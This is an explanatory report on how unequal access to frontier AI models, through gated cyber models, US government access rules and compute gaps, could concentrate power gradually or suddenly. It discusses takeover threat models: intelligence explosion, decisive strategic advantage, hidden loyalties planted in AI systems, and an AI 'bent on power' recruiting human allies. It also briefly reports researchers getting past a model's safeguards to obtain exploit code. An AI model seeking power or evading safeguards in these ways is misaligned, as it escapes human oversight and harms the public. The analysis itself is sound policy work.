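# How unequal access to frontier AI could concentrate power, gradually or suddenly

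## What is unequal access to frontier AI, and why might it concentrate power?

Unequal access to frontier AI means that some people, companies or governments can use much stronger AI systems than others can. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, whether or not its developer has released it. Some researchers fear that the few who hold such models could use them to gain lasting power over everyone else. This could take years, if those with a modest lead use it to extend that lead, or happen quickly, if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems.

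Mathematics offers a small example. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Mathematicians elsewhere could read the papers but could not give the model their own problems. A week before publication, an independent panel of mathematicians, whose advice OpenAI says it used, had warned of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI said that results without a machine-checked version might have faults, so the figure of 722 needs some caution.

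### Five ways to be without the strongest model

An AI model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) explains that in training, the developer changes these parameters many times until the system scores highly on a chosen objective. For the language model GPT-3, the objective was to predict the next word in text from the internet. Inference is the use of the trained model, such as when it computes an answer to someone's question. Both training and inference take compute, the processing work of specialised chips. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, but the cost of inference grows with every question, every extra copy and every hour that a copy spends on a problem.

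A finished model's parameters are stored in a file. The developer of an open-weight model publishes this file, so anyone with the necessary hardware can run the model. Developers of the strongest models generally keep the file on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can decide which customers to serve and which requests to answer. An access gap is the difference between the strongest AI one actor can use and the strongest another can use. It has five main causes.

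The most capable model may have no equivalent elsewhere. In the autumn of 2026, the highest-scoring public model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American developer Anthropic, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. A developer that is behind has to improve its own models. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from it.

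Developers also use their own models within the company, often before or without releasing them publicly. This is called internal deployment. The news site Axios spoke to more than twenty people with knowledge of internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. HuffPost Greece's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that, by their accounts, both companies have undisclosed models much more capable than those they sell. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that staff are debating whether to release such models or reserve them for internal use. These accounts are anonymous and include no test scores, so they show that insiders perceive a gap but not how large it is.

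Unequal access is hard for outsiders to measure because they see only what the developer shows them. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underpins particle physics. OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for its new results. Five physicists then held back the 1,147-page proof until they were convinced by it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. They released it about a month later, and only then could other specialists read it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit rejected much of what OpenAI had claimed for the proof.

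Some models are available only to approved users. Anthropic gave a handful of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, as The Next Web reported in *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. One was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws after a scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 271 after a later scan with an early Mythos Preview, by its own account in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). This was not a controlled comparison, since Mozilla ran the scans at different times and may have put different effort into them. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs, so Mythos's advantage was in how quickly it found them and how many it found. Still, software makers outside the programme had to search their own code with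 weaker tools. Mythos can also be used offensively. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, confirmed that it can carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own.

A developer may instead offer everyone a model but switch off some of its abilities for some users. For instance, it might sell the public a version that refuses to write attack code and let vetted security teams use one that complies. This gap is easy to overlook because both versions have the same name.

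Differences in money can create unequal access even when nobody withholds the AI. Constantin reports that results in OpenAI's mathematics release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute each, on average. A university could pay for that. But at that rate, an actor who could afford only one copy of the model would need 12,000 hours, or 500 days of running it continuously, to work through all 4,000 problems. An actor with enough chips could run 500 copies in parallel and finish in a day.

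These causes overlap in practice. In *Getting Access*, Woit writes, partly from hearsay, that a small group of theorists in the United States is getting preferred access to models and compute from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He adds that at the workshop where the group formed, many participants did not want to discuss their ideas in front of people connected to the laboratories, because they feared those people would use better models to exploit the ideas. A public release would give every physicist the model but would not change the difference in compute.

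### How large is a gap, and who is on each side of it?

A lead can be measured as a lag or as a capability gap. The lag is how much later the follower reaches a given capability level than the leader. The capability gap is the difference between what their systems can do at the same moment. The gap can grow even if the lag stays the same. If the leader improves by one point a month on some scale, a six-month lag amounts to a gap of six points. If the leader then speeds up to three points a month and the lag remains six months, the gap grows to eighteen points.

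The scale usually comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Artificial Analysis also produces a combined score but chooses its own tests, so 65 points on its index are not equivalent to 65 on the ECI. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and that Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it added, so part of the 18-point difference may come from the change in tests. A single score also hides differences between skills, so a developer that trails slightly overall could be far behind in cybersecurity, where a lead translates more directly into the ability to harm or protect others.

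Access to frontier AI can be unequal between a developer and the public, between developers, and between states. The mathematicians' complaint is an example of the first. Between developers, Epoch AI estimated that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. States can widen such a gap on purpose. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese entities, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of advanced chips. Wealth also creates gaps between states. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, expect countries that can invest more in AI to benefit sooner than developing economies.

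The gap in power between a government and its citizens does not always depend on frontier AI. In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone cited the Chinese authorities' use of facial recognition to watch Uighurs and other minorities, which did not require a frontier model in today's sense. The authorities had cameras, data and police to use with the software, and the people they watched had none of these.

### When does an access gap become a concentration of power?

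A better tool does not by itself give anyone power over others. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone can carry out his will despite resistance. They call the concentration of power extreme when AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order sustains itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

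One of the three conditions in this definition is that AI must enable an actor to acquire power. The actor may gain power through unequal access to models, through unequal access to chips and data centres, or by combining AI with another asset, such as a government's existing security apparatus.

The actor must then use that power to disempower most people. According to Stead and Hobbs, it could do so through political means such as coups, economic means such as dictating terms to everyone who depends on a developer's models, military coercion, or control over what a population knows and believes.

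Their last condition is structural entrenchment, and much of the argument for it concerns leaders' dependence on other people. Heads of state have always needed generals and officials who could turn against them, and company leaders have needed boards and senior executives. Ordinary people have had some hold over their rulers because the economy and the army depended on their labour. AI systems that do this work loyally could remove the need for these people's cooperation. A self-reinforcing capability lead could also protect leaders from external threats by weakening the rival countries or companies whose pressure has often led to changes of leadership.

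*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, likewise expects those in power to use an AI advantage to secure their position. *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post by the profile's author, connects this to access. Automation lowers the value of human labour and lets a small group command a large AI workforce. In such an economy, more capable AI would give one side a better workforce than its rivals, and more compute would give it a larger one.

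A developer that charges high prices for a model nobody can match has gained power but does not meet the definition, because its customers can still vote, sue it or move to a rival later. It is less clear whether a dictatorship within one country would qualify, because Stead and Hobbs refer in one place to a majority of people and in another to global disempowerment. They offer a way to sort scenarios but do not estimate how likely any of them is.

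Stead and Hobbs also distinguish three speeds at which unequal access to models can arise:

- Gradually, when a country or laboratory gains a lead in small steps and the lead then reinforces itself. The result is a structural advantage, one that the leader's position keeps reproducing, so that rivals cannot close it by ordinary effort.
- Rapidly, when an intelligence explosion in one laboratory or country suddenly opens or widens a capability gap. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Its most extreme form is self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing.
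- Instantaneously, when someone hacks an AI system, gives it hidden loyalties or seizes control of it. This is a different problem, because the new holder takes over an existing capability and does not have to out-develop anyone.

### The history of the sudden and the gradual route

The sudden route is the older idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He began the paper by tying human survival to building this machine early, but in this argument he left open who would own it.

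Ownership matters more in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the whole world. He called a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. This advantage is relative, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

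Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a slow rise in capability could make one group dominant. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, he discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget. Even a 10,000-fold increase in productivity, he wrote, would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. But if AI research suddenly became the resource that mattered most, he thought a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Without such an abrupt change, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional.

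If Christiano is right, a gradual lead looks like an ordinary commercial or military advantage, which existing institutions have some experience with. Daniel Kokotajlo took the other side in his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A soft takeoff is a slow rise in AI capability.

Clarke and Whittlestone consider both sudden and gradual concentration of power. In their sudden version, one group develops and controls much more powerful AI systems than anyone else and uses them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They compare this to the Spanish conquests in America. In the gradual version, the values of the most advanced actors slowly come to influence the rest of the world, without anyone having to plan a takeover. They compare this to the spread of the values of Western, industrialised and rich societies, which was helped by those societies' economic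 and military success. Automation might, for example, push labour's share of income close to zero, leaving control of the future to the minority who own most of the capital and the AI systems.

The Spanish parallel is weaker than it first appears. Commenters under Grace's post had already objected that disease killed many of the conquerors' opponents and that local rebels joined the conquerors in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system bent on power would find human allies too. His reply preserves the comparison, but it makes the outcome depend on divisions within the weaker side as well as on the technology.

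Clarke and Whittlestone are unsure whether AI will make societies more or less equal. They write that faster growth could reduce poverty, but they found little literature on how AI might reduce inequality in a lasting way. They are more confident that AI could help a group that already has power keep it. The group could use surveillance and manipulation to find and suppress opponents, or build its aims into AI systems that come to run society. Unlike people, who change their minds and die, such systems can pursue the same goals for a very long time.

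## Who has been kept from the strongest models, and who decided?

In 2026, American developers began to choose who could use their strongest models, and by the summer the US government was involved in those decisions. Nearly all the restrictions concerned cybersecurity. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help its user repair or exploit them, so whoever gets it first has a head start on both.

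### The developers pick their users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic explained that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers would be able to do the same once such models spread. It offered participants up to $100 million in free usage to repair their software before then. Anthropic also wrote that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and that cyber abilities like these were one more reason to do so.

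On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, so it reached at most one in a thousand of those who would need the tools. Anthropic said it could not open the model to everyone until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and that it knew of no developer that had built them.

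OpenAI took a slightly more open approach. It had already released GPT-5.5 to the public, and on 7 May it offered vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. An unnamed source told Axios that its abilities were roughly on par with those of Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI brought its security work together in an initiative called Daybreak, with three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, approved security teams could use it for defensive work through Trusted Access for Cyber, and a smaller group of verified defenders could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

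According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (22 June 2026), companies such as CrowdStrike, IBM and Accenture could build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the security products they sold, but their customers could not use the model directly. OpenAI had also made access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and some EU institutions. It wrote in the announcement that such defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", but it still decided who qualified for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

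### The US government steps in

The government had some early access to models before it made any formal rules. In May, several developers voluntarily agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, examine their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. President Trump then signed an executive order on 2 June.

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.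 BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have a model before the public gets it.

Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

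On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of US export-control powers for this kind of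 purpose.

The stated reason was national security, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the ban did little to hinder attackers, who could have used those models instead. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted Fable 5 back on sale. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, as Cyber Security News (2026) reported.

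On 26 June, the department let a group of American organisations, roughly 100 according to Quartz, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The wider group of Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated with the government.

The ban lasted less than three weeks, but some of the promises Anthropic made during it apply to every later model. According to Cyber Security News, the letter that lifted the controls cites Anthropic's agreement to report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access and a significant amount of compute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had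 "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI showed the government its plans for releasing GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, began on 26 June with a preview for a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, counted around 20 organisations and called them "government-approved", a stronger claim than OpenAI's. According to DW, officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find exploitable flaws.

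OpenAI complied but objected, writing that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Two people told The Information that chief executive Sam Altman had explained the request to staff two days before the preview. One said he had called it the best path to a wide release as soon as possible.

After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI announced a public release for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The official may be right about the law, since OpenAI described its preview as a response to a request. But the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI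 had good reason to treat it as more than advice.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

In mid-July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for government and industry to deal with software flaws. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had also begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews republished the report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* added that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. That article and Quartz's both rely on CNBC's sources, so neither independently confirms the report. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

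The June order supports only part of CNBC's account. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but has no role in choosing who may use a model. Separately, the order says developers may choose partners jointly with officials. If CNBC's sources are right, the administration has merged these two tasks and made joint selection compulsory in practice. The GPT-5.6 preview makes this plausible, but no published document confirms it.

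The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework for early access. The administration had still not published it in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know. The unknowns included which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and OpenAI has agreements with Japan, France and others. Those governments' access could depend on terms they have never seen.

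Meanwhile, the developers turned their temporary programmes into standing ones. On 6 October, Anthropic let security teams apply for three levels of access. By mid-November, it was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted security and biology researchers, while the public could use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI seems to have kept a similar division. In Anthropic's comparison with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's cybersecurity score comes from a separately named model, GPT-6 Cyber.

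China has also considered restrictions. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, most of them related to AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 of these and require licences for the other 26. The draft was open for comment for a month, but companies had to start registering such exports immediately, for example before licensing a listed technology to a foreign company. It is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model, particularly when its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants the registration data to help it decide what to license. The draft had not yet kept anyone from a Chinese model, but it could make the best ones harder to get abroad.

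### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company announced the model, and had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. For many of the flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing it now. So for a time, one company had a private list of weaknesses in every major operating system. Anthropic used the list to get the flaws fixed, but someone else could have used it to break into computers running those systems.

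Fable 5, the first model of Mythos Preview's class on general sale, came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement, so they were perhaps three months ahead of ordinary customers. Outsiders could gauge what they were missing, because Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview and dozens of other organisations used it. The internal OpenAI model behind the 722 mathematics papers was harder to judge, because outsiders could not test it.

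If officials ask a developer to delay a model's public release and the developer keeps using the model itself, this internal gap grows by the length of the delay. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was unusual because it also restricted use inside the company, barring Anthropic's foreign employees from models they may have helped build. Such an order can slow a developer's own work as well as its sales.

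### Is access becoming scarcer for everyone else?

In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicted that access to frontier AI would soon become scarce and selective. He wrote after Mythos and Daybreak launched, but before it was clear what the US government would do. He named security, compute and government involvement as causes, and expected each to reinforce the others.

Security concerns make developers cautious about whom they serve. They might give a dangerous new model to defenders first, then to customers they trust, and to everyone only when it is no longer the best available. They also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability within six months, the developer has only that long to earn back what it spent on research. Leicht therefore expected stricter identity checks and more restrictive terms of access.

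The companies and the government cited security for every American restriction described above. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. According to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, which the company had planned to release in November.

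But Leicht was too pessimistic about public access. He thought that consumers and small companies might never get direct access to a frontier model, only to limited products built on it. Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version, on the same day as Mythos 5 and let any developer build on it. Outside the restricted fields, Fable performs almost as well as Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks that Fable's safeguards block.

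Within those fields, ordinary users lose more. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the safeguards to catch many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A programmer who is only debugging her own code may therefore get an answer from the weaker model.

Leicht argued that Microsoft can sell another copy of an ordinary program at almost no cost, but each additional user of an AI model takes up chips that could have served someone else. He did not expect efficiency gains to solve this. In his view, they make last year's abilities cheap while the newest abilities become more expensive, so a successor to Mythos would not cost less than Mythos.

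So far, customers who got access have not faced the rising prices Leicht predicted. Anthropic listed Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about a third as much. This does not prove that frontier work has become cheaper, since a newer model may use more tokens on a task and a company can set prices below its costs.

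There is better evidence that developers ration their capacity. OpenAI planned to offer an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Cerebras chips, to selected customers first while it expanded capacity. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and then had to pay with usage credits. These are limits on speed and quantity, and neither company gave a chip shortage as its reason for withholding a whole model.

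Chinese developers have a much harder time getting compute because the US government restricts their access. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026).

Leicht expected the American government to get new models first and then use its control for purposes other than safety. He gave the NSA as an example, because an intelligence agency with a secret stock of software flaws would want to know which ones a new model can find, so that it could use them before anyone fixed them. The June order creates such a period of early access. It calls for rules on how the government may use the models during that period but does not specify them.

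He also thought that the government would eventually use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations. There is less evidence for this. The government had put pressure on a developer, but over what the government itself could do with the developer's models. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company asked for its contract with the Defense Department to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones in June, which could reflect a preference for domestic companies or just the national-security concern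 behind the original order. None of this amounts to refusing an ally a model to win a concession.

### Were the restrictions short and made for safety?

In defence of the restrictions, most of them ended quickly. Counted in days, those on whole models lasted between two and nine weeks:

| What people lacked | Who lacked it | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any Mythos-class model | Everyone outside Anthropic and Glasswing | 7 April to 9 June | 63 days |
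| Fable 5 | All customers | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | American partners that regained access first | 12 June to 26 June | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside OpenAI and about 20 organisations | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |
| Mythos-class cyber abilities without the public safeguards | Everyone without approval | 7 April to at least mid-November | Over 7 months |

These delays are much shorter than the 6 to 12 months within which Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos. They also did some good. By early June, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When Mozilla or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who uses its software is safer, including people who will never have access to Mythos. And the developers gave up sales while they waited, which makes it hard to believe they were using safety as an excuse to gain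 market power.

This defence is weaker for the restriction in the last row. The public got these models' general abilities fairly quickly, but only approved organisations can use their cyber abilities, which bear most directly on power over others. This may well be the safest arrangement, since it is not obvious that everyone should have a model that can attack networks on its own. But it means that a small number of people decide who may defend or attack with the best tools, and it has already lasted longer than any of the other delays.

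A decision made for safety reasons can also be unsound. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the standard from the Fable 5 order to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic is plainly self-interested, but the concern about process doesn't depend on that, because without a published standard, neither the company nor its customers could tell in advance what would trigger a ban or end one.

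### Who controls access now?

Developers still decide first whether to release a model, which abilities to switch off and which organisations to approve. The US government can overrule a decision to release, as it did formally with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and informally with GPT-5.6. It is unclear whether the government now also approves each partner, because the reports about Gold Eagle are disputed. Foreign governments, smaller companies and independent researchers can apply for access or complain if they do not get it.

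Their best alternative is a model from another country. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out on the day of CNBC's report and matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that the US would lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that the rest of the world ignored. Washington has less control over access when a similar model is available abroad. If China limits exports of its own best models, as its October draft would allow, people whom the American companies turn away will have fewer alternatives.

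It is much harder to tell whether early access has given anyone a lasting advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI count the flaws their partners found and repaired, but they do not compare those partners' later sales or security with those of competitors who had to wait. A single two-month head start might matter little once everyone has similar tools, but it would matter more if the same organisations got one every time. In October, Anthropic moved the existing members of Project Glasswing into one of its new access levels, which also covers future models.

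## How could a modest lead grow into a lasting advantage without a sudden jump?

A lead matters more if it helps the leader get further ahead. In 2022, Whittlestone and Clarke described how the companies with the largest market share have the most data, compute and research talent, which lets them build the best products and increase their market share further. This feedback loop can widen a lead without a breakthrough. But followers also learn from the leader, and usually spend less to do so than the leader spent. A modest lead will last only if the leader gains more from being ahead than its followers gain from copying it.

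### How being ahead can help a developer stay ahead

A lead can grow most directly through a loop in which a better model attracts customers and investors, and the developer spends their money on chips to train an even better model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition in the AI market, explains why companies are willing to spend so much on this. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and the model's performance, so a company can estimate how much additional chips will improve its model before it buys them. Chips also attract researchers, who want to work where they can build the most advanced models, so a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire them. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI even tried to keep money from its rivals by insisting that investors agree not to fund them.

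This loop works only if the leader makes money from its lead or persuades investors that it will. In November 2024, the top models were so similar that developers competed on price, and many observers thought the prices barely covered the cost of running the models. A lead in revenue also offers little protection against followers that can get money from a rich owner or another business. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models. Google and Meta can pay for AI research from their advertising income.

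Economies of scale favour the developer with the most customers, because training costs the same however many people use the model. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a developer with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to cover the cost, while one with 10 million needs $100. The same model can also edit text, check code and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost over many industries. As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra think this helped push three start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, into deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024. Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million for a licence and hired its founders and most of its staff.

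But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether training costs or expected profits would rise faster. If profits keep up with costs, the market may support as many developers as before. Korinek and Vipra also assume that a trained model is cheap to run, which is less true of models that work on a problem for hours.

A popular model also gives its developer data about what users ask and which answers they like, which can help improve the model and attract more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show when this feedback loop could produce a monopoly. The market tips towards one company when the ratio of the loop's strength to the rate at which the advantage decays exceeds a critical value. According to the paper, this ratio was low when developers trained mostly on fixed public datasets, but it should be higher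 now that they rely more on people's ratings of answers and on AI-generated data.

The data loop may not be so strong. Korinek and Vipra write that user data is not the main source of improvement in these models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can help a laggard more than a leader if each additional batch improves a model much less than the one before. Another million conversations would then help a developer that has one million much more than a developer that has a billion. Synthetic data could also weaken the loop, because a developer with few users but plenty of chips can generate its own training data.

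Customers may stay with the leader even after a rival has caught up. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how a company that builds on a model learns to test it, write prompts for it and connect it to other software. Some of that knowledge is useful only with the same family of models, so a company that switches to another family has more to learn than one that stays. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which Korinek and Vipra say put them ahead of their competitors. The early access also gave them more time to get used to OpenAI's models. Customers can protect themselves by designing their software to work with several models, or by using an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

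Governments could become dependent in the same way. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson imagines an AI company that tries to make the government rely too heavily on its services. The company lobbies for favourable rules and fights competition cases in court, warning that any disruption would damage the economy. So far, the US government has been willing to give up a leading supplier, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026. It could do so partly because other American companies sold similar models.

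Regulation can help a leading company even when the company did not ask for it. Korinek and Vipra cite European privacy law, which restricts the transfer of data between companies. This may protect users, but it also favours the companies that already hold the most data. But a company that becomes very powerful gives politicians and rivals a reason to oppose it. Competition authorities in the US, the UK and the EU issued a joint statement about AI in July 2024, when the market was still small. Davidson expects a government to have strong national-security reasons to stop a company from building up its own industrial power.

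### Would a leader stop selling its best model?

Developers currently make money by selling access to their models, which also gives the businesses that buy it a better tool. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that developers may eventually profit more by keeping their best model to themselves and selling only the products built with it.

The argument depends on the size of the lead. If one or two developers are far ahead, they can charge a high price for access and don't need to do anything else. If several are level, competition pushes down the price of access, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products or owns the chips to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have a narrow lead, according to Big Technology. A developer in that position will soon have to compete on products. It could use its newest model to build software that other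 companies cannot build with older ones, and then spend the profits on the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic both already sell their own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

A developer that withheld a model would lose much of its income from selling access, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. A rival with a similar model could take its customers. This loss of income is a good reason to expect at least some access to continue. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also rejected withholding models, saying he wants to put the technology "in everyone's hands", though his statement does not bind the company.

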